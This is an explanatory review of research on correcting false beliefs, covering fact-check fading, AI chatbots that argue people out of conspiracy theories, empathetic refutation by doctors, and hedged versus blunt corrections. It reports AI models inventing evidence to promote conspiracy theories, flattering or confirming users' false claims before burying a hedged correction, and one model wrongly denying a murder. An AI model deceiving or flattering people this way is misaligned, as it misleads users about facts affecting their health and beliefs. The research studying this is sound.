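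Reading the false claims raised belief by less than 0.07 points. This implies that people who read a claim and its fact-check ended up believing it about half a point less than people who had read neither. In the warehouse experiments, a correction could at best undo the booklet's effect on belief. But real claims are already in circulation, so a fact-check can also remove belief that people held before the study.

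A study of COVID-19 myths in the United States, Britain and Canada had less encouraging results. It tested fact-checks of four claims, including that antibiotics cure the disease and that China created the virus as a weapon. The fact-checks immediately reduced the perceived accuracy of the claims by about 30% in the American sample and 45% in the British one. When the researchers surveyed the Americans and the British again some weeks later, they could no longer detect the effect. Their estimates suggest that at most about a quarter of the original reduction remained in the United States and a third in Britain. Reading the fact-checks twice worked about as well as reading them once.

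It isn't clear why the effects faded so much faster here. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found a large effect after three weeks, but their 21 claims included trivia that hardly anyone promotes. People were hearing about COVID-19 every day, so a single fact-check had to compete with everything else they heard. Memory probably matters too. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, corrections lasted longest when they showed the false headline together with the true one, largely because people were later better at recognising which headlines had been corrected.

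Belief that Obama was born in the United States rose when he released his birth certificate in April 2011, but had fallen back by 2012. Forgetting of the correction and repetition of the false claim may both explain the decline, but we can't tell from the polls how much each contributed.

### Why false beliefs outlast their corrections

Nyhan thinks political myths survive because people forget corrections or never see them, and because the myths are repeated. In his view, this explains their survival much better than backfire does. The people who most needed fact-checks rarely saw them and took in the most misinformation. In the weeks before the 2016 election, Americans with the most conservative news diets got about 20% of their online news from untrustworthy sites.

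Nyhan also considers whether surveys overstate how many people hold false beliefs, because some people may give an answer that makes their party look good without believing it. Researchers test this by paying people for correct answers. On the most prominent disputes, payment reduces false answers only modestly, so most people who give false answers probably believe them.

An AI assistant can reach people who believe a false claim more easily than a fact-checker can. A fact-checker has to find them, whereas the apricot user brings the claim to the assistant and can read the correction seconds later. This only helps with people who mention the claim, and the correction still comes after they first heard it, possibly years earlier and from someone they trust.

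A correction's effect can fade even if the correction reaches the user. The assistant may explain the evidence once, while the neighbour recommends apricot seeds every weekend. In one experiment with AI dialogues, belief stayed lower for two months, but the COVID-19 results show that we can't assume this for every correction. An assistant can make the effect more likely to last by explaining what the evidence does show, and by briefly correcting the claim again if the user returns to it.

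An AI shouldn't respond by adding warnings about misinformation everywhere. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, in which prominent ways of fighting misinformation made people less likely to believe false claims but also more doubtful of true ones. Warnings that lead a cancer patient's family to distrust the seeds could also make them doubt the oncologist, whom they need to trust.

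Fading also means that a weak correction may have almost no lasting effect. If three-quarters of any reduction in belief disappears within a month, a plain correction that first lowers belief by 3 points still leaves it 0.75 points lower, while a hedged one that first lowers it by half a point leaves it only about 0.1 points lower. The effect of a hedged correction might fade more slowly, but defending hedging on that basis would require evidence.

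## What makes AI corrections persuasive: evidence, rapport and source

Most of the corrections described so far were short texts, identical for everyone in a group. A chatbot can respond to each person's reasons for a belief, and experiments with such chatbots have produced some of the largest and longest-lasting reductions in false belief. But these conversations combine evidence, friendliness and an apparently impartial speaker. If friendliness is the main reason people change their minds, an assistant might be almost as persuasive when it softens its verdict, but if the reason is the evidence, hedging about it could make the correction much less effective.

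### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported two main experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory in their own words and explained what had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, condensed this into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model over about eight minutes. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers gave the model each person's reasons and told it to argue against the theory. Everyone else discussed an unrelated topic with it, such as whether cats are better companions than dogs.

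Arguing against the theory lowered belief by about 20%. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points further than in the comparison group, and 27% of people ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers asked the first group again after ten days and after two months, belief had not detectably risen. Even if everyone who had dropped out by then had returned to their old belief, the effect would have been nearly 13 points.

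Correction reduced belief even among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the group that worldview backfire predicts will resist most. The effect was smaller than for other participants, but their belief still fell by about 6 points more than in the comparison group. Among people who thought that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election, the difference was about 11 points.

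The standardised effects were 1.15 and 0.79, compared with the benefits of 0.4 or 0.5 that meta-analyses report for ordinary corrections. Part of the gap arises because Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher. This reduced the spread of the starting ratings, and dividing a fall by a small spread gives a large number. The falls in points are easier to interpret. The participants were also people who take online surveys for money, and a committed believer may never agree to discuss the theory with a chatbot.

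A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of the AI's messages and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme, and the AI didn't talk them out of believing it. But there were too few of these participants to say much about how the AI handles true theories.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

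The 2024 experiments couldn't show which part of the conversation persuaded people. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reported two further experiments designed to identify it. In the first, 1,290 believers talked to GPT-4. One group had much the same conversation as in 2024, and each of the others had a version with one feature changed.

| Version of the conversation | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
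|---|---|---|
| Baseline, as in 2024 | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly did worse than the baseline. The AI in that version still said the theory was false, but then used analogies, stories about other false beliefs and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the person to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks and the firefighters who tried to save them. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

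Some of the 3.8 points may be regression to the mean rather than persuasion. This experiment had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, but the next one did, and belief in that group fell by 1.4 points. A plain verdict and a moving story may therefore achieve very little without evidence. An example would be kindly telling the apricot user that the seeds don't work and describing a family who regretted trying them, without mentioning that doctors have tested amygdalin or that it releases cyanide.

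Two more versions checked whether the researchers' way of measuring belief had exaggerated its fall. The sentence that people rated often included their own evidence for the theory, so someone might lower the rating after conceding a detail while still believing the theory. When the researchers left that evidence out, belief fell by 13.3 points. Explaining a belief might also change how strongly people rated it, so the researchers asked another group for a rating before the explanation. Belief in that group fell by 10.3 points.

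The second experiment had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. The full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points. Other participants got only one message, which the AI wrote to answer the reasons they had given, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. After adjusting for starting beliefs and for drift in the comparison group, Costello and colleagues estimate that one message kept 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. One message leaves room for a specific rebuttal but little time to build a relationship or wear someone down. An assistant answering a single question about apricot seeds is in much the same position.

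### Whether rapport helped

Rapport means making someone feel understood, through common ground, patience and attention to their feelings. The experiment wasn't designed to vary rapport, but two of the versions reduced it. When the researchers told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, it kept roughly the same amount of evidence but dropped much of the friendly material, and its rapport score fell by 1.4 standard deviations. Asking for short replies cut the AI's text from an average of 1,226 words per conversation to 588 and lowered rapport by 1.1 standard deviations. Neither change made the AI detectably less persuasive. The version without evidence had as much rapport as the baseline but was far less persuasive.

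Another model, GPT-4o, produced these scores by rating the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 tactics. Costello and colleagues grouped the tactics into five kinds and calculated how each kind was related to the fall in belief, holding constant the other four and the version of the conversation.

| Content of the AI's first message | Extra fall in belief for each additional standard deviation (points) |
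|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 4.9 |
| Sources and experts | 3.2 |
| Rapport | −0.1 |
| Harms and empathy | −0.8 |
| Stories and metaphors | −1.1 |

The last three figures could all be zero, and the first is only a rough guide. Messages in the version without evidence scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on facts. At 4.9 points per standard deviation, belief should have fallen by about 9 points less. The actual difference was about 7 points, even though these messages also cited fewer sources, which should have widened the gap. Nobody randomly assigned the amount of evidence in each message, and the AI may use more facts against theories that are easy to refute, which people may also give up more easily. The experimental comparison is stronger evidence that facts matter, but the version without evidence left out facts, reasoning and citations together, so we can't tell which of them mattered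 most.

Rapport may still contribute to the effect. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points from the baseline, which is more than half of the full 10.9-point effect. If friendliness contributed 3 of those points, the experiment would probably have missed the drop when it was removed. For the version that only informed people, the results are compatible with an effect anywhere from nearly 4 points smaller than the baseline to nearly 5 points larger.

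The experiment also tested a narrow range of behaviour. The researchers never told the AI to be especially warm or rude, and no version hedged its verdict. Presenting the conversation as a debate changed what people read beforehand but not the AI's instructions about content, so it doesn't show how people react to a hostile opponent. The experiment therefore supports including evidence and suggests that friendliness is optional, at least above some ordinary level of politeness. An assistant can still be kind to someone whose mother has cancer, since there is no sign that kindness weakened the correction.

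People's own explanations are consistent with this. Those whose belief had weakened mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their particular claims. Many of those whose belief hadn't changed complained that the AI gave too little evidence or depth, while others thought it was biased. People aren't always right about why they changed their minds, but these answers are little evidence that unpersuaded believers mainly wanted a gentler tone.

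### When there are few facts to give

If persuasion depends on evidence, a chatbot should struggle to counter a conspiracy theory that is only a few days old. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024 and after another killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analyzed data from 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first shooting and 1,042 with such views about the second. Some discussed their theory with a Google Gemini model, some read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the shooting, and some talked to the model about cats and dogs.

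After both shootings, the conversations lowered belief by about 7 points more than talking about cats and dogs did. That is roughly half the effect in the 2024 experiments on older theories, though the participants and models also differed. The conversations also lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list did, which implies that reading the list lowered it by only about a point.

Facts seem to persuade when they address a person's own reasons for a belief. The list may have done poorly because it was the same for everyone, whereas the chatbot could respond to each person's suspicion. Someone who thinks that the Secret Service let the gunman onto a roof learns little from 15 points that don't discuss the roof. The single message in *Just the Facts* also addressed each person's stated reasons, and it did well without any back-and-forth.

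After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on facts and argument than it did with older theories. It asked more questions, recommended credible sources more often and put more emphasis on how much was still unknown. In one message it distinguished a lack of full transparency from a deliberate cover-up. The emphasis on what was unknown reflected real uncertainty, though it may look like the hedging in a softened correction.

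The scarcity of facts also makes lower ratings harder to interpret. A lower rating shows that people moved away from a theory, which is an improvement only if the theory is false. Investigators had not settled everything about either shooting when the experiments ran, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that an unfolding event could turn out to involve a real conspiracy. In 34 of the conversations recorded after Kirk's death, the AI also wrongly told people that he had not been murdered.

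Some evidence suggested that the conversations made people more sceptical of later theories. Two months after the first Trump shooting, police found a gunman hiding on one of Trump's properties. People who had discussed the earlier theory with the AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. But after the Kirk conversations, the researchers found no overall difference in beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was about 3 points lower, and this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had come back to answer.

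### Who the correction seems to come from

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept an AI's evidence because they think of machines as neutral. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though everyone was talking to GPT-4o. The label made no detectable difference, and neither did instructing the model to write more like a human. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described the expert in terms that showed they had pictured a person, and 21% suspected an AI.

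The experiment also included people who held non-conspiracy beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones. Their belief fell by only 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. Every participant had a corrective conversation, so there was no untreated group for comparison, and part of each fall may be ordinary drift. Still, the result suggests that what works on conspiracy theories may not work as well on other beliefs, such as those about apricot seeds.

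Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with COVID-19 conspiracy theories in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They expected an AI label to help, because people might feel less judged by a machine. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly twice as much among those who believed they were talking to a human, such as a journalist or a communication student. People also rated the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to think for themselves.

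The two studies differ in subject and date, and Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially about their health. Part of the gap may also arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Those people may have been harder to persuade, and nobody in the AI group was screened in a similar way. The excluded people resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Boissin and colleagues kept such doubters in their main analysis and found no difference with or without them.

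Trust in AI seems to matter somewhat. *Just the Facts* combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that belief fell by about 2 more points for each extra point of trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Belief still fell by nearly 11 points among people whose trust was a standard deviation below average. People who trust AI more may also differ in other ways, so an experiment that changes trust gives better evidence.

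DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether a warning about political bias makes ChatGPT less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before talking to ChatGPT, some participants read a warning that it was biased against their political party, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the other side. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without the warning and by 0.86 points with it, or 28% less.

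The people who had read the warning also wrote more and argued back more. On average they still gave up much of their false belief, though someone reading the transcripts might have concluded that the corrections were backfiring. Worldview backfire predicts this kind of counterarguing, but here it only weakened the correction. The experiment had no group that skipped the corrective conversation, so it may somewhat overstate how much belief fell.

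Sometimes the false claim comes from the chatbot itself. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* describes an experiment in which a friendly chatbot called Drew made small talk with people and then told them something untrue, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Belief fell by nearly the same amount whether Drew, an expert chatbot or a web page made the correction. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and at 4.8 when another source did. An assistant that has wrongly encouraged the apricot user would do well to correct the mistake itself.

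This experiment also offers some evidence that rapport helps. When Drew corrected its own error, people who said they had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38), but there was no such link when the correction came from elsewhere. However, everyone got the same friendly small talk, and participants described their relationship with Drew only after the correction, so those who found it convincing may have remembered the conversation more fondly. Each group also had only about 33 people. The finding is a reason to test rapport by varying it, which neither this experiment nor *Just the Facts* did.

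### Arguing people into false beliefs

An AI that can argue people out of conspiracy theories might also be able to persuade people to believe them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Starting with unsure people made the two directions comparable, because a committed believer's confidence can fall further than it can rise. Fact-checks classified about 91% of the theories as false.

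| Model and instructions | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Standard GPT-4o promoted the theories as readily as the version without safeguards, and about as effectively. People in these first two experiments also rated the AI arguing for the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more. Judging the conversations by how much people liked them would therefore have favored the ones that misled people.

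One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, this rose to 99%. The researchers then had the AI rebut its false claims, and the participant's confidence dropped to 10%. On average, the correction in the first experiment lowered belief by 19 points, leaving it about 6 points below where it had started. This is the opposite of a backfire, even though people had just heard a persuasive case for the belief. But the correction came within minutes and told people outright that the AI had misled them, which is unlikely to happen when someone uses a chatbot to spread propaganda.

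Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories, but it still refuted them about as well as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Even when it followed its instructions, it could still raise belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. For example, an AI could give the apricot user a false impression by saying that amygdalin breaks down into cyanide, that cyanide kills cells, and that chemotherapy also kills cells. Checking each statement separately wouldn't catch this, because all three are true.

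The last three models in the table were allowed to invent evidence. A fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused or argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build a capable model that resists being used this way, even though most models in the experiment didn't.

Two results suggested that the truth had an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the fourth, participants drafted social media posts about their theory, and arguments against it changed what they were willing to share much more than arguments for it did. This may be because people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

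### Whether true answers have an advantage

Conspiracy theories are an odd test of whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth, because people may find them exciting or already know that experts reject them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. After people answered, an AI tried to persuade them of whichever answer the researchers had assigned it.

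In the first experiment, each person answered a question they had little confidence about, and the AI argued for the other answer. It persuaded them 76% of the time when its answer was true and 82% of the time when it was false. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the second experiment also found no advantage for true answers on such questions. People who don't know which answer is right have little to check the AI's reasoning against.

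True answers did better than false ones when people felt sure of themselves. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, about questions people had answered confidently, the AI succeeded 84% of the time when it argued for true answers and 57% when it argued for false ones. Jones and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the result didn't hold up in the opening conversations of the third experiment. In the fourth, which used confident answers throughout, the AI's figures were 78% and 63%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Some knowledge of a subject probably helps people resist a false argument, but the AI still won most of these exchanges when it argued for a false answer.

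Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Just the Facts* that rapport made no difference, though a student unsure about a physics puzzle is in a different position from someone defending a conspiracy theory. The AI was also often arguing for the wrong answer, and a tactic that helps with true and false answers alike makes an assistant more influential without making its users better informed.

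People could learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they saw the right answers. In the third experiment, the AI tried to talk students out of the correct answer they felt surest about. Among students who had seen the right answers for four earlier conversations, it succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right in all four and 21% if it had been wrong in all four. Among students who never saw the answers, it succeeded 38% of the time after being right and 48% after being wrong, a difference that could be chance.

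Someone who asks an assistant about apricot seeds is usually in the same position as those last students. They can't test the answer themselves, and a patient's health over the next few months may depend on so many things that they never learn from it whether the advice was good. Persuading such a person doesn't show that the assistant was right, and they end up better informed only if what it told them was true.

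## Courtesy, hedging and praise within a correction

The conspiracy experiments found almost no link between rapport and persuasion, but no version of their AI hedged its verdict, so they don't show what happens when gentler wording also makes the verdict harder to see. Doctors must decide how gently to word a correction whenever a patient repeats a false claim about vaccines, and research on how they handle this provides the strongest case for gentleness.

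### Affirming the concern, then refuting the claim

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that began as a treatment for substance abuse. The counsellor asks open questions, listens, sums up what the person has said and encourages any reasons they give for change. A doctor who uses it to discuss vaccines first builds trust and finds out what worries the patient, then asks permission to offer information. The doctor accepts that the decision belongs to the patient. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in the United States, Canada and France in which this approach made people more favourable to vaccination.

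Doctors using motivational interviewing are supposed to resist the urge to rebut a false opinion, so they don't plainly say that it is wrong. A doctor might ask the apricot user what they hope the seeds will do, and then whether they would like to hear what trials of amygdalin have found.

*Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* reports that health workers have asked for training that deals with misinformation more directly. Psychologists designed the empathetic refutational interview to provide it. The doctor asks about the patient's concerns, affirms the feeling or value behind them, explains why the patient's claim is wrong and then gives facts about vaccines. In *Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview*, Holford (2022) gives the example of a patient who says that doctors overuse vaccines. The doctor can agree that doctors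 prescribe some medicines too often without agreeing about vaccines.

The reasoning resembles the theory of worldview backfire. Holford argues that distrust, fear or political values often underlie a specific claim, and that patients resist a correction when they feel these are under attack. Holford cites studies that reported backfire, including the 2017 experiment on vaccine myths whose result did not replicate in a larger sample. But the case for gentleness doesn't depend on backfire, because a patient who feels insulted may stop listening, or stop coming, without believing the claim any more strongly. Schmid (2026), in *Debunking health misinformation with empathy*, proposes that empathy could also make a correction less uncomfortable to read and easier to believe.

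*The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* (2024) reports four online experiments with 2,545 people. In three of them, participants read a conversation between a doctor and a patient who complains, for example, that the authorities now recommend vaccines for every minor illness. One experiment, with 1,100 people, compared an affirming refutation with a bare statement that vaccines are safe and effective. Readers found the affirming reply more compelling, rating it 5.18 out of 7 against 3.72 for the bare statement. But the affirming reply was also the only one that contained an argument, which could explain the whole difference.

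A later experiment with 700 people added a blunt reply that made the same argument. The affirming reply began, "I can see why you wouldn't automatically trust that vaccines are necessary." The blunt one began, "That's not true", and used colder, more impersonal language. The supplement to *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* gives these averages:

| | No refutation | Blunt refutation | Affirming refutation |
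|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the doctor's reply (1–7) | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.83 |
| How compelling the reply was (1–7) | 2.72 | 3.68 | 4.13 |
| Openness to hearing more (1–7) | 3.79 | 3.81 | 4.16 |
| Trust in the doctor (1–5) | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.03 |
| Rise in acceptance of vaccines (1–7) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Readers supported the affirming reply more than the blunt one. It also scored higher on compellingness, openness and trust, but those differences could all be due to chance. Fasce and colleagues nevertheless cite these experiments as showing that affirmation improved all three. Vaccine acceptance hardly changed in any group. In a further group that received only facts about vaccines, it changed by 0.15, about as much as among people who went through the whole interview.

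The affirming reply left out "That's not true" and never said that Tom was wrong. It granted that diseases can sometimes seem mild, then introduced its argument with "But". This made the reply both kinder and less direct, so we can't tell which change readers liked. A reply that began "I can see why you'd worry about that, but it isn't true" would have separated the two.

The researchers also used software to count signs of conversational receptiveness, a style that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view. The affirming replies acknowledged and agreed with Tom more, disagreed less and contained more hedges. This style is risky in a correction because hedging is a normal part of it, and a hedge about the facts, such as "apricot seeds may not cure cancer," misstates the evidence. A speaker can instead hedge about the listener's situation, as in "You may have heard this from someone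 you trust," which is receptive without weakening the correction.

### A test with real patients

Fasce and colleagues divided 30 Romanian general practitioners into three groups. They trained one group in motivational interviewing and another in the empathetic refutational interview, and left the third untrained. The doctors then talked to 334 patients who were hesitant about vaccines against flu or HPV, a virus that can cause cancer.

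Willingness to get vaccinated rose by 1.79 points among patients whose doctors had learned the refutational interview, by 1.26 points with motivational interviewing and by 0.43 points with untrained doctors. But the refutational group started at 4.20 and the untrained doctors' patients at 5.39, so regression to the mean would have made the refutational group's score rise more even if the training did nothing.

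After the researchers adjusted for where patients had started and which doctor they had seen, the refutational group was still more willing than the untrained doctors' patients, while the result for motivational interviewing fell just short of significance. Attitudes towards vaccines no longer differed clearly between the groups. Patients whose doctors used motivational interviewing were more likely to book an appointment (an increase of 34%). The 28% increase for the refutational interview could have been due to chance.

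This study is better evidence for gentleness than any online experiment, because it involved real patients deciding about their own health. The method with a direct refutation did about as well as the method without one, and patients were no less satisfied with it, so the study doesn't show that doctors should avoid saying that a belief is false. It included only 30 doctors, so a few good talkers could have influenced the results. It also measured attitudes, willingness and appointments, but didn't measure how many patients still believed a specific false claim when they left.

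Gentleness can go too far. One of the doctors, who had trained in motivational interviewing, said in an interview that they would never again tell a patient "It's not true". They now always say "Yes, it's true" and then offer another side, so a patient could easily go home and report that the doctor agreed.

### Warmth without a weaker argument

Li Li Hwangpo and colleagues separated warmth from argument more cleanly in *Social perspective-taking as a catalyst to building common ground between opposing parties*. They asked 558 Americans whether every state school should have to teach about climate change, then showed them a mock Facebook post in which a teacher argued for the other side. Some saw only the argument. For others, the teacher first called the reader's likely reasons valid or praised the reader's likely intentions.

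The website Silicon Canals reported in August 2026 that affirming people's reasons made the teacher seem much fairer (a standardised effect of 1.37) and made people expect to get on better with the teacher (0.69). Praising their intentions had roughly half as much effect. Part of the gain in fairness came from the design of the experiment, because a post that states the reader's reasons contains more of the reader's side.

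Neither affirming people's reasons nor praising their intentions detectably changed how far their opinions moved. Across the whole sample, opinions shifted 0.80 points towards the teacher's view on a ten-point scale. The extra effect was 0.13 standard deviations for affirming reasons (plausible range −0.05 to 0.33) and 0.05 for praising intentions.

The teacher disagreed plainly throughout. But the dispute was about policy, and the teacher could honestly call the other side's reasons valid. An assistant can't honestly say that about the reasons for believing that apricot seeds cure cancer, though it can call the wish to help a sick parent valid.

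Self-affirmation leaves the correction itself unchanged. People first think about values that matter to them, which is supposed to make them feel secure enough to accept unwelcome facts. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate* (Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies, the first with 585 parents. Some reflected on their most important values, and others on values that mattered little to them. The parents read either a correction of the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism or a passage about feeding birds.

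The exercise did not make parents with negative views of vaccines more willing to vaccinate future children, and may have made them less willing. The correction reduced belief that vaccines have serious side effects, but not belief in the link with autism. If the main obstacle were a threat to people's sense of themselves, the exercise should have helped these parents most. But reflecting on one's values is very different from reading a kind sentence, so the result is weak evidence about whether an assistant should express sympathy.

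### Blunt and hedged replies on social media

Hedging might also help by making a correction sound less like an attack. An analysis of arguments on Reddit found more hedges in the persuasive ones, though people who hedge may also argue better in other ways. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) later tested hedging in an experiment, reported in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*. They predicted that hedged corrections with more explanation would work best.

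In one study, 2,228 Americans saw a series of real and false headlines and said whether they would share each one. The 1,589 people who chose to share a false story then imagined getting a public reply. The blunt version began, "No way do I believe this article—it's definitely not true." The hedged version began, "I'm not sure about this article—it might not be true." Participants wrote an answer, and other people rated how far each answer accepted or resisted the correction.

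People found the hedged reply politer and less aggressive. Hedging made no clear difference to whether they would answer, how much they resisted or how much they said their belief had changed. Their written answers were very slightly more accepting after the hedged reply, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Martel and colleagues caution that their estimates were imprecise, so the lack of evidence for an effect does not show that wording has none.

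Readers who saw the hedge "it might not be true" also learned in the next sentence that fact-checkers had rejected the story. Both versions cited Snopes, a fact-checking website, as saying either that the headline was false or that it came from a site that deliberately makes up stories. The experiment tested how confident the speaker sounded, whereas an assistant that calls the apricot claim "still debated" changes what the reader learns about the evidence.

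The extra explanation made no difference either, but it described only the website behind the story and gave no facts about the story itself. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that specific evidence made AI corrections persuasive.

*Do the right thing* (Bode, Vraga and Tully, 2020) compared rude, affirming and neutral corrections on social media in an experiment with 610 people. All three kinds pointed out the misinformation and offered credible information instead, and all three reduced false beliefs. If even rude corrections work, an assistant doesn't need courtesy to prevent backfire, though it may have other reasons to be courteous.

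### How AI models word their disagreement

The corrections on social media were a couple of sentences long and had no other purpose. A chatbot's correction is often part of a much longer answer to another request. *Pushback in a Haystack* examined how models word their disagreement in such answers and what readers take from them.

The researchers took 179 multiple-choice questions from a test of academic knowledge and turned each one into three false statements and one true one, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They gave the statements to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student studying for an exam mentioned the statement and asked for search terms or study resources, or a professor asked for academic papers about it. The student and the professor take the claim for granted, as the apricot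 user did when asking about shops.

When students and professors mentioned a false statement, the models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers. They mixed pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all answers to these requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this most, in 60.1% of its answers. Most models tended to put the praise or confirmation before the pushback. When the models pushed back, they usually did so without explicitly saying that the statement was false.

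Ignorance doesn't fully explain this, because the models refuted false statements more often when someone asked directly whether they were true. They also pushed back less if the student said a statement came from a textbook rather than a friend. The apricot user might therefore get a plainer answer by asking "Do apricot seeds cure cancer?" than by asking where to buy them.

These percentages depend on what counts as pushback. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the phrases, and its labels agreed fairly well with native speakers' labels, though it had most trouble with indirect pushback. It counted only phrases that commented on the user's statement. If a student gave the wrong length for the solar cycle and the answer gave the right one without mentioning the difference, that didn't count. More than 65.3% of the answers may therefore have contained the correct information, but a student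 who doesn't know the subject could easily overlook a contradiction that nobody points out.

The researchers also tried starting each answer with the words "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. This made models push back more often, and some reached the rate they achieved in English when someone asked directly about the statement. It reduced praise and hedging but didn't always remove them. Some models also began to push back against true statements, so a developer who used this method would have to check that it didn't replace missed corrections with wrong ones.

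### What readers took from the answers

For the experiment with readers, the researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of a false statement from 1 to 5, read a model's answer to a student who had mentioned it, listed the three best search terms in the answer, and rated the statement again. Each person did this for five statements. Listing search terms hid the experiment's purpose and gave people the same reason to read the answer as a student would have.

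The researchers randomly assigned each person to one kind of answer:

| Kind of answer | What it contained | Whose ratings moved reliably towards the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | Several phrases such as "is false", with no praise or confirmation | English and German speakers |
| Indirect pushback | One or two lines of hedged disagreement | Nobody's |
| Affirmation, then indirect pushback | At least two phrases of praise or confirmation, then hedged disagreement | Chinese speakers |
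| Affirmation only | At least two phrases of praise or confirmation | Nobody's |

English speakers called the false statement somewhat or very inaccurate in 28.7% of their ratings after indirect pushback and 46.7% after explicit refutation. The German figures were almost the same, at 28.6% and 43.8%. Explicit refutation worked better, but even then, participants called the statement inaccurate in less than half of their ratings.

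Only about 25 people in each language saw each kind of answer, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gap was similar in English and German even though the statements differed, which makes it less likely to be a fluke. The explicit answers also repeated their disagreement, while the indirect ones contained at most two lines of it, so some of the advantage may have come from repetition rather than directness.

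### Why a reader might miss the verdict

The most likely explanation is that many readers missed or misunderstood the disagreement. The models' answers to students and professors averaged 46.7 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback. A reader scanning for search terms could easily miss a remark that a claim "needs a minor adjustment". For the experiment, the researchers chose answers with the relevant phrases in the first fifth of the text, where readers were more likely to notice them than if they had come later.

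A reader who notices a hedge still has to interpret it. "This may need some additional scrutiny" could be a polite way to say that a claim is false, or could mean that experts are unsure. If the answer has also called the claim insightful, the reader has to decide which remark to take seriously. Wu and colleagues found that people sometimes misread which side an AI has taken.

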